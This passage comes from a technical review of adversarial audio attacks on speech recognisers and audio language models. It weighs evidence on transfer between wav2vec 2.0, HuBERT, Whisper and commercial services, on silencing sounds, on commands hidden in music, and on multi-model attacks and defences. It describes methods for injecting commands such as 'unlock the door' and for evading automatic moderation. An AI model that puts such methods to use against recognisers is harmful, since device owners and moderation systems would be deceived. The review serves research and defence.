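These results refute the claim that targeted transfer between separately built recognisers is impossible, but they are weaker evidence that robustness matters more than similarity. To show that, the researchers would have had to test robust and ordinary perturbations of equal loudness on models of varying similarity. Instead, they compared their results with the earlier seed experiments, whose perturbations were both much fainter and less robust. The commercial systems' designs were also secret, so how much they differed from DeepSpeech is unknown.

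### Two CTC models and Whisper

Newer work examines recognisers that people actually use. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, describe an attack on live speech. The attacker transcribes the first one to four seconds of a sentence, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, predicts the next words. A small network then uses the sound and the text to generate three seconds of perturbation, which the attacker plays over the speaker's next words at an SNR of 20 dB.

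They trained this generator separately against wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, then tested each set of perturbations on the other model and on Whisper-small. For comparison, they computed one fixed perturbation to play over every recording. The table gives the average word error rate over twelve combinations of listening time and delay.

| Attack | On the attacked model | On the other CTC model | On Whisper-small |
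|---|---|---|---|
| Generator trained against wav2vec 2.0 | 21.4% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| Generator trained against HuBERT | 19.2% | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Fixed perturbation made on wav2vec 2.0 | 13.3% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| No attack | about 2% | about 2% | about 4% |

Measured by the increase in word error rate (WER) over clean speech, the attack trained against wav2vec 2.0 kept nearly half of its strength on HuBERT and almost none on Whisper. These figures understate the damage to the disturbed speech, because they cover whole recordings and the attacker disturbed only three seconds of each. Within those three seconds, the median WER on HuBERT was 56 per cent in the most successful setting, while the median on Whisper was zero in every setting.

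A fourth version of the attack used the recogniser's own transcript of the upcoming words instead of a prediction. It did no better on Whisper, averaging 4.5 per cent, and none of the four methods raised Whisper's WER by more than about 1.5 points.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the barrier is the target's architecture and not the attack, because they changed the attack in several ways and Whisper resisted it each time. They also ruled out some other explanations, such as poor predictions by the language model. But all four attacks came from self-supervised CTC models, which don't share Whisper's audio features, decoder or training. They leave open whether adding an encoder-decoder model to the attacker's training would overcome the barrier.

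They also didn't train the generator against Whisper itself, so it is unclear whether Whisper resisted because it differs from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT or because this kind of attack is weak against Whisper in general. Nafez and colleagues did make Whisper's transcripts useless with fainter perturbations computed on Whisper's own base model, but they could adjust the perturbation to the whole recording, which an attacker on live speech can't do.

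The barrier may also be lower in the other direction, from Whisper to CTC models. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that changes the features a self-supervised speech model extracts from a recording, then turns the altered features back into sound with a neural vocoder. Recordings made this way with Whisper-small as the surrogate also raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT recognisers, more than the competing attacks did. The attack may be unusually well suited to those two targets because it works on self-supervised features, but the result still shows that a recording made using Whisper can cause errors in CTC models.

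### Audio encoders in multimodal models

Some of the same components appear in models that answer questions about video. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, attacked three such models by altering the videos' soundtracks. VideoLLAMA2 uses an audio encoder called BEATs, while Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni use encoders similar to Whisper's. The researchers computed one ten-second perturbation per attack, repeated it over every clip and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong.

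A perturbation made on VideoLLAMA2 to attack its final answers changed 10.3 per cent of them. The same perturbation changed 4.6 per cent of Qwen 2.5 Omni's answers and 3.6 per cent of Qwen 3 Omni's, which Hussain and colleagues describe as limited transfer. But the attack was weak on the Qwen models even when the perturbations were made on them, changing only 5.1 and 4.4 per cent of their answers. VideoLLAMA2's perturbation was therefore 80 to 90 per cent as effective on each Qwen model as one made on that model.

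Another attack targeted the audio encoder and was far stronger on VideoLLAMA2, changing 89 per cent of the answers. To test whether it also affected other encoders, the researchers compared each encoder's output for the clean and altered sound using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two outputs point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For VideoLLAMA2's encoder, similarity fell to 0.50 under the attack made on it and to 0.70 and 0.75 under attacks made on the Qwen encoders.

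The source of the attack hardly mattered for the Qwen encoders. Qwen 2.5 Omni's similarity was 0.74 under its own attack and 0.75 to 0.77 under the others, and Qwen 3 Omni's was between 0.93 and 0.96 throughout. These comparisons assume that the rows of the published table are the encoders under test. The paper's discussion partly implies the reverse, but the rows include an encoder that the researchers used only for testing. The attack on VideoLLAMA2 was fairly specific to its encoder, but an attack that barely moves its own target can't show whether attacks transfer.

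Hussain and colleagues also tested the perturbations made on VideoLLAMA2 against Whisper Large-v2. Two succeeded on more than 97 per cent of recordings, which they attribute to loudness. Both had more power than the original sound, one about fourteen times as much. Loudness may not be the whole explanation, because the quieter of the two was less than 1 dB louder than another perturbation that had little effect on Whisper. The result has little bearing on attacks that a listener wouldn't notice, because both perturbations were so loud.

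### Which difference protects Whisper?

Whisper differs from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in audio features, decoder, output units and training all at once. It outputs pieces of words, whereas the other two are CTC models that output characters. It was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, while they were fine-tuned on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech after self-supervised pretraining. Xie and colleagues mention all of these differences, and also that Whisper can use the clean speech on either side of the disturbed section. This use of context seems the least likely to matter, since the transformers in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT can also relate the disturbed frames to the rest of the recording.

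No single factor can be credited, but the other experiments make some more plausible than others. The decoder looks like a weak candidate on its own, because untargeted attacks transferred easily from CTC to an encoder-decoder in Olivier and Raj's test with a shared encoder. Training looks like a stronger candidate, because targeted transfer changed when researchers removed self-supervised pretraining and kept the architecture the same. The evidence on audio features is the weakest, because the digit experiment changed them for every copy together and none of these studies tested an attack across two front ends with everything else equal.

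A fairly small experiment could settle the role of the decoder. Researchers could freeze the encoders of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, then train both a CTC output layer and a token-by-token decoder for each, using the same transcribed speech, to produce four recognisers. If attacks made against the wav2vec 2.0 encoder with CTC also worked on that encoder with a decoder, but not on Whisper's encoder with CTC, then Whisper's protection would not come from its decoder.

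Separating the effects of audio features and training would take more work, because each published encoder has its own fixed combination of the two. Researchers would have to train eight types of model, all the same size, covering every combination of waveform or log-mel input, with or without self-supervised pretraining, and one of two separate speech collections. Training at least two copies of each type, with different seeds, would give a baseline for transfer when nothing else differs. Researchers could then compare that baseline with the transfer between any two types that differ in one choice.

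The researchers would also have to test each model with an attack built against it and with random noise at the same SNR, to distinguish a model that resists everything from one that resists only attacks built against other models. Small models would reduce the computing needed. But transfer was 42 per cent for the digit recogniser and zero for DeepSpeech, so the researchers would have to repeat at least the most important comparisons with models as large as real systems.

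## Does it matter whether the attacker wants chosen words or only errors?

A second recogniser may fail to output the attacker's words and still get the speaker's words badly wrong. Olivier and colleagues measured both effects when they tested their targeted attacks on other recognisers. The table gives the word-level success rates on the four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining, for a faint and a louder perturbation.

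| Recogniser | Chosen words, SNR 30 dB | Any errors, SNR 30 dB | Chosen words, SNR 22 dB | Any errors, SNR 22 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CTC (multilingual) | 7.5% | 76.4% | 3.5% | 83.4% |
| Speech2Text | 7.3% | 63.3% | 2.3% | 74.6% |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 5.9% | 86.4% | 1.5% | 76.8% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 6.5% | 90.6% | 1.2% | 76.1% |

Hardly any of the attacker's words appeared in the transcript, and some that did may be coincidental matches on common words such as "the". But the recognisers also got most of the speaker's words wrong. By comparison, on clean speech M-CTC gets about 22% of words wrong and the other three get only 2% to 4% wrong. Olivier and colleagues report no test with random noise, though noise with a thousandth of the speech's power seldom does this much damage.

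All four models produced the chosen words even less often when the perturbation had about six times as much power. An attacker who wants a particular sentence therefore can't count on a louder perturbation to make up for differences between recognisers.

### Why exact targets transfer badly

Olivier and colleagues attribute the gap to how much an attack has to get right, which they call target precision. They compare speech with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten possible labels. A speech attacker with a vocabulary of 170,000 English words can choose among about 10²⁶ five-word sequences. Singling out one sequence takes about 87 yes-or-no choices, compared with three or four for one of ten labels.

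The size of that number matters on a second recogniser, where the attacker can no longer correct the output and a transcript close to the chosen words is much more likely than an exact match. It doesn't make an attack hard when the attacker has the model, since white-box attacks regularly produce exact sentences.

To test the idea, Olivier and colleagues designed image attacks that specified one wrong label, then the classifier's top two labels in order, then its top three, and so on up to all ten. The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on the network it was made for, however many labels they specified. On another network, success fell from above 30 per cent with one label to about 10 per cent with many, the rate expected from random guessing.

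This supports the argument less than it seems to, because the score is the average share of positions that match. If the top label still transferred 30 per cent of the time and the other nine matched only by chance, at 10 per cent each, the score would be (30 + 9 × 10)/10, or 12 per cent. The result shows that a full ranking doesn't transfer, but the top label may have transferred as well as before. The attack also gave the labels random probabilities, some probably close together, so a slight difference between networks could have changed their order.

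In the other test, which made a speech attack less precise, Olivier and colleagues trained five small recognisers that differed only in their random seeds and tried to add the word "But" to the start of each transcript. The attack worked for 96 to 100 per cent of recordings against the attacked model and for an average of 18 per cent against the other four. The rate for individual pairs of models ranged from 11 to 28 per cent.

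Olivier and colleagues contrast this with the zero per cent for whole phrases in the earlier seed experiments. But those experiments used DeepSpeech, and the team did not try whole phrases on its own five models, so part of the difference may come from the design of the recogniser. The word "but" is also short and common and fits in front of almost any sentence, so a rarer word might have transferred less often. Still, the result agrees with the seed experiments in one respect, because the only targets that transferred there were transcripts to which the network already assigned a high probability.

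Their explanation is that a more demanding target relies on more of the patterns that the attacked model has learned, and the attack fails if the other model hasn't learned them too. A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an attack uses ten patterns, and another recogniser has learned each of them with probability s, independently of the rest. If the chosen sentence needs all ten patterns, and a single one is enough to cause a serious error, then

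P(chosen sentence) = s¹⁰ and P(serious error) = 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰.

If two recognisers are similar (s = 0.9), the chosen sentence transfers 35 per cent of the time and an error almost always transfers. If they are more different (s = 0.5), the chosen sentence transfers about once in a thousand attempts, but an error still transfers 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real patterns are neither independent nor equally important. They show how the same difference between recognisers could nearly eliminate attacks that need chosen words and have almost no effect on attacks that need only errors.

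Language models can undo some of this protection. Most of the pretrained recognisers that Olivier and colleagues attacked can use a language model to choose between possible transcripts, and switching it on raised the success rate of targeted attacks by 8 to 17 percentage points. The attacker's target sentences were ordinary English, so when the recogniser produced one with a few mistakes, the language model tended to correct them.

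### Early attacks that only caused errors

Researchers found ways to cause errors in several recognisers well before targeted attacks, which aim for chosen words, transferred between them. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, removed sound instead of adding it. They split a recording into components, discarded the weakest and rebuilt the audio from the rest. The title comes from a recogniser that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville".

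The attack removes faint parts of speech that people can do without but that recognisers all depend on, whatever their networks look like. It needs no gradients, and it takes at most 15 attempts on a recogniser to find how much to remove. A small loss can affect a whole sentence. After the researchers damaged one speech sound in "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", Facebook's Wit service returned only "nope".

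Abdullah and colleagues used the 1,000 most common English words to estimate how often audio made to fool one of five recognisers would also fool another. Google's model for telephone speech was the hardest to fool. They estimated that audio made to fool it would also fool the older Sphinx system 42 per cent of the time and the other three recognisers between 78 and 87 per cent of the time, but that audio made to fool DeepSpeech would fool Google's telephone model only 3 per cent of the time.

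These figures are predictions. The researchers calculated the average distortion needed to fool each model, then counted how many recordings made on another model had at least that much, without playing them to the model in question. A recording with less distortion might still succeed on an easy word, and one with more might fail because it had lost the wrong components. The strong effect of direction follows partly from the method, since recordings made on a model that is hard to fool contain more distortion by definition. The predictions are plausible for an attack that damages the signal generally, but they are much weaker evidence than a direct test.

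How well people understood the altered speech is also less certain than Abdullah and colleagues suggest. In a telephone listening test with 61 participants, average accuracy was 90 per cent for the altered parts and 98 per cent for the rest. The researchers reported no significant difference because they used a threshold of p < 0.01, but the result, p = 0.024, would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05.

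In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) used DeepSpeech to compute a single perturbation, about nine seconds long, that an attacker could add to almost any recording. They also tested it on a recogniser based on WaveNet, which has a different architecture. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the transcript by more than half its length in characters.

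| Largest change to any sample (16-bit scale) | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 72% | 27% |
| 200 | 80% | 31% |
| 300 | 89% | 42% |
| 400 | 88% | 63% |

Between the last two rows, the perturbation became much more effective on WaveNet but no more effective on DeepSpeech, the model it was designed to attack. Success on DeepSpeech had already levelled off, so it was a poor guide to how often the perturbation would cause errors in other models.

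Some of the increase on WaveNet may have come from the noise itself. Neekhara and colleagues showed that random noise at the same level as the perturbation harmed DeepSpeech far less, but they did not report the same check for WaveNet. Even the largest perturbation was fairly quiet, though, peaking about 30 dB below the peak of the speech.

A reusable perturbation may transfer better than one made for a single recording because it has to work on thousands of different sentences, which probably favours general weaknesses over the quirks of one example. Neekhara and colleagues didn't compare the two, so this remains a guess.

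### Speech rebuilt from altered features

The recordings in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* caused errors across a wider range of modern recognisers. The attack alters speech features from WavLM, a self-supervised model, and rebuilds speech from them. The aim is to make the transcript as wrong as possible while keeping the speech natural.

The researchers used only Whisper-small to guide the attack, and raised its word error rate (WER) from 4.75 to 75.43 per cent. The same recordings had a WER of 52.96 per cent on Whisper-large, 42.12 per cent on a wav2vec 2.0 CTC model and 39.80 per cent on a HuBERT one. When they switched off the part of the objective meant to cause errors, the rebuilt speech had a WER of 6.6 per cent. Passing speech through the vocoder therefore explains little of the damage, at least on the recogniser used for that check.

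Ten volunteers had much less trouble with the altered speech. They transcribed it with a WER of 5.47 per cent and judged 86 per cent of the pairs of clean and altered clips to be indistinguishable. The alterations also caused errors when the researchers played 100 sentences through a loudspeaker and recorded them again on smartphones. WER was then 78.23 per cent for the altered speech and 7.45 per cent for clean speech.

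This attack transfers from Whisper to CTC models and rebuilds the speech instead of adding noise to it. Its success therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the failure of attacks made on CTC models to transfer to Whisper, which Xie and colleagues attributed to Whisper's architecture.

Other results in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* suggest that the kind of change made to the recording matters more than the direction of transfer. The researchers also used Whisper-small to make several conventional attacks that add noise, and most of these did little harm to the CTC models, so reversing the direction was not enough to make added noise transfer well. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers matched the attacks by a minimum standard of sound quality, not by loudness. But loudness would have been a poor basis, since a vocoder can change almost every sample of a recording without changing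 how it sounds.

Self-supervised features may help the attack against the two CTC models, but they can't explain the damage to Whisper-large, which may instead result from its close relation to the model that guided the attack. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to guide the same attack with a CTC model and test it on Whisper. They would also need to repeat the attack with features from a model without self-supervised pretraining.

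Noise made on CTC models can cause errors in some encoder-decoder models, such as the two in the first table. But Olivier and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds for each of those perturbations, which an attacker can't do on live speech.

### Sounds that silence Whisper

Some attackers may want the recogniser to produce no transcript. Whisper ends each transcript by generating a marker that tells the software to stop. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) created a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper generate this marker first, so the transcript is empty. The attacker plays the sound just before the speech and doesn't need to know what the speaker will say.

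Raina and colleagues made a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, and each sound made its model transcribe nothing for more than 97 per cent of recordings. Without the attack, the transcripts averaged nearly 18 words. The exceptions were mostly long recordings, and their transcripts still lost at least about half their words. The sounds also worked on talks, television programmes and other speech that the researchers hadn't used to make them.

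The sounds worked less reliably when the researchers asked the same models to translate instead of transcribe. For French speech, success fell from 99.9 per cent on the smallest model to 10.5 per cent on the medium one. The researchers had made the sounds using English speech, so the change of language and the change of task may both have weakened the attack. Success tended to be lower for languages less like English.

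A sound made for one Whisper model may have no effect on another. Wong and Shen (2025) tested this in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* with the English-only versions of Whisper-tiny and Whisper-small. Sounds made for Whisper-tiny silenced it on 80 per cent of recordings, and those made for Whisper-small silenced it on 95 per cent. Neither set produced any empty transcripts on the other model, whose WER stayed at roughly 33 to 36 per cent, about the same as without an attack. An easier version of the attack, which allowed a few words before the marker, did not transfer either.

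Wong and Shen used a sound with a quarter of the peak amplitude that Raina and colleagues allowed, tested only two small models and ran most experiments once. But Raina and colleagues also concluded that a silencing sound was unlikely to work on a model that the attacker hadn't used to create the sound.

Target precision doesn't explain this failure very well. To silence Whisper, an attacker has to control only the first token it generates, whereas a chosen sentence requires control of many. By that measure, silence should transfer more easily.

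Raina and colleagues suggest that each model associates a different sound with the end marker. This is plausible because no sound in real speech corresponds to the marker. Two recognisers must learn roughly the same sounds for "door" to transcribe people correctly, but they need not learn the same noise for "stop". Precision therefore matters, but so does whether the models have learned to link the same sounds to the same output.

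Silencing sounds can also fail when the model they were made for is changed. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, a silencing sound made on Whisper-small raised that model's WER to 99.52 per cent. On four versions of the model with adversarial training, WER was about 6 per cent, almost the same as without an attack. The rebuilt speech still gave those four versions a WER of 67 to 71 per cent.

### Commands, transcripts and silence

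A second recogniser is most useful when a device acts on spoken commands. To unlock a door, an attacker must make every recogniser the device consults output the right words, and asking the owner for confirmation whenever the transcripts differ is only a small inconvenience. This protection is weaker if the recognisers had similar self-supervised pretraining, because many of the attacker's chosen words may then transfer from one recogniser to another.

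Attacks that aim for a chosen command can also be reused across recordings. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes perturbations that, when added to almost any speech, make a language model with audio input respond as the attacker wants. The researchers made one perturbation for each of three target responses, including "Unlock the door". Average success across several collections of speech ranged from 72.8 to 92.6 per cent, depending on the target, while random noise never succeeded. These tests measured transfer between recordings, not between models, so they don't show whether a different model would have stopped the attack.

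Any serious error is harmful in captions, medical dictation or meeting records. A second recogniser can still reveal the attack by making different errors, but if both are wrong, someone has to listen to the recording to get the correct text. An attacker who only wants to make automatic transcription unusable has then succeeded, even though the system detected the attack.

Small changes in wording may be more dangerous than a new sentence or complete nonsense. An added "not" can reverse an instruction while leaving nearly every other word correct. The experiment with "But" suggests that one extra word transfers more easily than a whole phrase. A detector that tolerates ordinary differences between transcripts could also miss the extra word, even if only one recogniser was fooled. None of these experiments tested words that reverse the meaning of a sentence.

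Silencing a recogniser is most useful to someone who wants to get past automatic moderation. Raina and colleagues give the example of hate speech in a video, which a moderation system might miss if it received an empty transcript. They mention transcription by several diverse models as a possible defence, but add that it is expensive and that few systems in use do it. The evidence so far suggests that a sound made to silence one recogniser would leave another working. If an attacker silenced both, the two transcripts would be empty, so comparing them would not reveal the attack, though a separate check for speech could.

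The same attacks can protect people from surveillance. Abdullah and colleagues designed theirs for dissidents whose government transcribes telephone calls, and Raina and colleagues suggest using silencing sounds to protect private speech. Differences between recognisers are a problem for these speakers, because they don't know which one the eavesdropper uses, and an eavesdropper with several needs only one that still works.

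## Can one recording be built to fool many recognisers at once?

Most of the experiments so far tested transfer from one recogniser to another. Attacking the whole group jointly is easier, and a simplified calculation shows by how much.

### A toy calculation

One idealised example has n recognisers that respond exactly linearly to a perturbation δ. Recogniser i has a gradient gᵢ of length 1, and it fails once the dot product gᵢ · δ reaches a threshold m. The angle between any two gradients has the same cosine, c, so c = 0 is the perpendicular case described earlier. No real recogniser is this simple, but the example has an exact solution.

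The smallest perturbation that fools recogniser 1 is m·g₁, which has length m. It pushes every other recogniser by only c·m, so it fools none of them unless c is 1.

To defeat all n, every push has to reach m, so together they must add up to at least nm. Their sum is (g₁ + … + gₙ) · δ. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and g₁ + … + gₙ has length √(n(1 + (n − 1)c)). Dividing nm by this length gives the smallest possible joint perturbation:

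‖δ‖ = m · √(n / (1 + (n − 1)c)).

A perturbation along the sum of the gradients achieves this minimum because it pushes every recogniser equally. The table shows how many decibels louder this perturbation is than one that attacks a single recogniser.

| Number of recognisers | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 9.6 | 3.0 |

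When the gradients are perpendicular, fooling four recognisers takes only twice the amplitude needed for one (6 dB more). With a cosine of 0.5, it takes about 1.26 times the amplitude (2 dB more). If the cosine c is above zero, the joint perturbation never needs to be longer than m/√c, which limits how much extra recognisers can help the defender. At a cosine of 0.5, the attacker never needs more than 3 dB above the amplitude for one recogniser, however many are added.

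The toy model also shows why attackers compute perturbations on several surrogates. Suppose they want to fool one more recogniser, which they can't access and whose gradient has the same cosine c with all the others. With n surrogates, they need a perturbation of length (m/c) · √((1 + (n − 1)c)/n). At a cosine of 0.5, this is 6 dB louder than the perturbation needed to fool one known recogniser if they have a single surrogate, and 4 dB louder if they have four. At a cosine of zero, the perturbation has no effect on the extra recogniser, however loud it is and however many surrogates the attackers have.

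### What the toy leaves out

Real gradients differ in size as well as direction. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable variation between the gradients of DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Google's Lingvo. If an attacker simply adds up the losses, the model with the largest gradients can dominate the search. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) cites earlier work that traces transfer to the size of the target's gradients, the variability of the loss that the attacker optimises, and the alignment of the target's gradients with the surrogate's, which is the only one of the three factors that the toy model includes.

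Real recognisers also don't respond linearly. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) made adversarial recordings and then scaled the perturbations down. HuBERT's word error rate was 193 per cent at full amplitude and 158 per cent at three-quarters, but only 59 per cent at half.

An attacker who wants recognisers to output chosen words has to meet many conditions on each one, and the conditions for two recognisers can conflict. In the toy model, two recognisers with a cosine of −0.9 need a joint perturbation 13 dB louder than one recogniser does, and at −1 no perturbation defeats both. For very similar recognisers, the toy model can underestimate how much louder the joint perturbation must be. One trained model should have nearly the same gradients in three number formats, but the joint attack on all three was still a decibel or two louder than the attack on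 one.

### Commands hidden in songs

Some early attacks fooled commercial systems with commands hidden in music. *CommanderSong* (2018) tested songs made to fool Kaldi on two products from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, an online transcription service and a phone app. Songs containing the commands "open the door" and "good night" always worked on both. "Airplane mode on" worked 66 per cent of the time on the online service and never on the app.

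*CommanderSong* reports that none of the songs tested worked on DeepSpeech. The researchers therefore took ten recordings that already fooled Kaldi and applied Carlini and Wagner's attack until DeepSpeech output the command as well. The modified recordings still fooled Kaldi, so one recording can fool both systems. When Zeng and colleagues attacked the two systems in turn, however, their recordings stopped fooling Kaldi. The perturbations in *CommanderSong* may have been stronger to begin with and so survived the second attack better, but that is a guess.

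In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked commercial recognisers whose models they couldn't inspect. For each service, they trained a small local model to imitate its answers to about 1,500 queries. They then computed perturbations by alternating between this model and an unrelated Kaldi model. The table shows how many of the ten commands had at least one recording that worked.

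| Service | Transfer without an imitation model | Imitation model and Kaldi |
|---|---|---|
| Google, telephone model | 10 | 10 |
| Google, command model | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 10 |
| IBM | 3 | 10 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 1 | 4 |

The researchers also played recordings through a loudspeaker to voice assistants and to a phone that recorded the sound for IBM's service. Using both models, they succeeded with 49 of 50 commands, compared with 13 using transfer alone. The test was lenient, since a command counted as a success if it worked at least twice in up to 30 plays. However, 38 of the 50 commands worked more than a third of the time.

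Both the imitation and the unrelated model seem to have been necessary. Recordings built with an imitation model trained on 5,100 queries, but without Kaldi, fooled Google's command model for one of four commands. Recordings built with a pair of models trained without any of Google's answers also worked for one of four.

Each set of recordings was made for one service, so these results don't show one recording fooling every service. But seven recordings made for other assistants also worked on Apple's Siri in January 2019, though they had stopped working by July of that year.

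### Three recognisers attacked together

Guo and colleagues combined three quite different recognisers: DeepSpeech (a CTC model), a Kaldi hybrid system and Lingvo (an encoder-decoder). They hid commands such as "turn off the light" in four-second clips of music. One version of their attack followed the gradient of a randomly chosen model in each round. Another added the three gradients together, giving the largest ones less weight. They then tested the recordings on three commercial services that they had not used to compute the gradients.

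The table shows how many of 20 recordings worked on each service. For comparison, it includes earlier attacks on single models.

| Models used to make the recording | Alibaba | iFLYTEK | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 1 | 0 | 2 of 10 |
| Lingvo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kaldi (*CommanderSong*) | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Kaldi, with random parts of the input set to zero | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| All three, random choice | 14 | 12 | 15 |
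| All three, weighted sum | 8 | 14 | 13 |

The joint attacks did far better than ordinary attacks on one model. But attacking only Kaldi while setting random parts of the input to zero did almost as well. The Kaldi-only test was easier, because it used a single command and the researchers queried the services as they made each recording, counting a success if any version worked. The joint attacks also set random parts of the input to zero, so it is unclear how much of their advantage came from using three models.

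Louder perturbations may have helped too. The journal version of the paper, which has 50 recordings and the same average success rates, gives an average SNR of 13.3 dB for the random version and 17.7 dB for the weighted one. The perturbations made on DeepSpeech alone were much fainter, at 26.5 dB.

Guo and colleagues counted successes on each service separately. Of the 20 recordings from the random version, 14 fooled one service, 12 another and 15 the third, so anywhere from 1 to 12 could have fooled all three. A detector's designer would need to know the exact number.

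Guo and colleagues also write in the abstract that "data relevance" is low in images but high in speech. They are referring to the context within a recording, not to overlap between training sets. A recogniser relies on neighbouring sounds to transcribe a word, whereas they consider pixels in an image to be weakly related. They did not test whether recognisers trained on the same data are easier to fool together.

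### Chosen commands without any queries

*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest success rates for chosen words. The researchers attacked four small recognisers together, two based on convolutional networks and two on transformers. Some used CTC, and others used a transducer, which like CTC predicts symbols along the audio but also takes into account the symbols it has already output. The researchers hid ten commands in five songs and never queried the systems they wanted to fool.

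Fang and colleagues report a success rate of 100 per cent on 16 open recognisers, four online services, Siri and Amazon's Alexa. They say two earlier attacks without queries succeeded only about 30 and 50 per cent of the time. Ten of the 16 open recognisers were larger versions of the four surrogates, so transfer to those is less surprising. Four others were versions of Whisper, which is an encoder-decoder. None of the surrogates was an encoder-decoder, so the attack produced chosen words on a different type of recogniser, where Xie and colleagues' attacks from CTC models could hardly cause errors.

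Unusually, though, the attack starts with synthetic speech of the command, mixed into the song just loudly enough for all four surrogates to output the command, and then refines this added sound. Any working recogniser will transcribe a spoken command if it is loud enough, so a recording that works on all of them always exists, however much they differ. Their differences can only force the attacker to make the added sound louder or easier to notice.

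In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues mixed eight spoken commands into songs without further optimisation, at about the same SNR as their own attacks (6 to 14 dB). Seven of the eight never worked in ten plays. Fang and colleagues' perturbations were mostly much fainter than these commands, so their optimisation probably mattered a great deal. But Chen, Yuan and colleagues played the songs through loudspeakers to voice assistants from 2019, and newer recognisers given the audio file directly may pick up fainter speech.

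The average SNR was 19.7 dB for the open recognisers, 21.9 dB for the online services and 15.8 dB for Siri and Alexa. SNR depends on the recording, not the recogniser, so these averages must come from different sets of recordings. The results therefore don't show that any single recording fooled all 22 systems.

### Whisper and HuBERT attacked together

Xie and colleagues asked whether adding an encoder-decoder model to the attacker's training would let attacks transfer from CTC models to Whisper. Zhang and colleagues' attack, T-SemAttack, comes close to testing this. It is untargeted and alters a recording to change its MFCCs and push the internal features of several networks away from their original values. These networks include HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and a speech tokeniser, which turns speech into units that a language model can process.

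The average SNR was between 16 and 18 dB. The table gives the WER on the attacked models and on seven recognisers that Zhang and colleagues did not use to make the recordings.

| Recogniser | Used in the attack | English, one speaker | English, many speakers | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | Yes | 157% | 189% | not tested |
| Whisper | Yes | 111% | 126% | 109% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | No | 64% | 104% | 145% |
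| iFLYTEK | No | 50% | 72% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | No | 46% | 49% | 60% |
| Fun-ASR | No | 44% | 64% | 29% |
| FireRed-ASR | No | 34% | 65% | 19% |
| Qwen3-ASR | No | 27% | 37% | 19% |
| Doubao | No | 20% | 30% | 6% |

The same recordings ruined the transcripts of both Whisper and HuBERT, so their differences don't prevent a joint attack that only needs to cause errors. Damage to the other seven recognisers varied widely. Their average WER was about 41 per cent on the single English speaker, compared with about 4 per cent for random noise slightly louder than the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 61 per cent for the attack, but that includes the two models they used to make it.

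Zhang and colleagues also looked for a direction shared by the surrogates' gradients. On 30 recordings, a perturbation along this direction gave HuBERT a WER of 155 per cent. The full attack gave 192 per cent, and the attack with the shared direction removed gave 26 per cent, all at the same perturbation limit. In the toy model's terms, this suggests a cosine well above zero. But HuBERT was one of the models used to find the direction, and they acknowledge that the balance between the shared direction and the rest of the attack varies with the target.

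Their explanation is that the encoders share a mel-scale input and similar representations of speech. The shared input doesn't fit HuBERT, which takes the raw waveform, as Xie and colleagues point out in contrasting it with Whisper. Similar representations are a more plausible reason. They would also help explain why the attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which alters speech features using only Whisper as a guide, could cause errors in CTC models. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) likewise attributes poor transfer to perturbations that fit one surrogate too closely, and notes that using several surrogates favours features the models share.

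No one seems to have published a joint attack yet that makes Whisper and a self-supervised CTC model output the same chosen words. Olivier and colleagues' targeted attack on two surrogates used only self-supervised models, and it transferred poorly to recognisers without self-supervised pretraining.

More surrogates may add little if they are too alike. Nafez and colleagues attacked six versions of one surrogate, saved at different points in its training. This took about twelve times as much gradient computation as attacking one version, but raised the WER of two defended Polish recognisers by only about 2 percentage points. *Generating Audio Adversarial Examples with Ensemble Substituted Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reported its best results with a group of substitute models. Their success rate was above 80 per cent, but this was only 2 per cent better than the latest earlier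 method.

### Secret or randomly chosen recognisers

A defender could keep the auxiliary recognisers secret. In the toy model, suppose the defender has five recognisers and the attacker has access to four of them. If the cosine is 0.1, fooling all five requires a perturbation 15 dB louder than fooling one, compared with 5.5 dB louder if the attacker had access to all five. If the cosine is 0.5, the figures are 4 dB and 2.2 dB. Hiding one recogniser therefore adds nearly 10 dB when it is very different from the others, but less than 2 dB when it is fairly similar.

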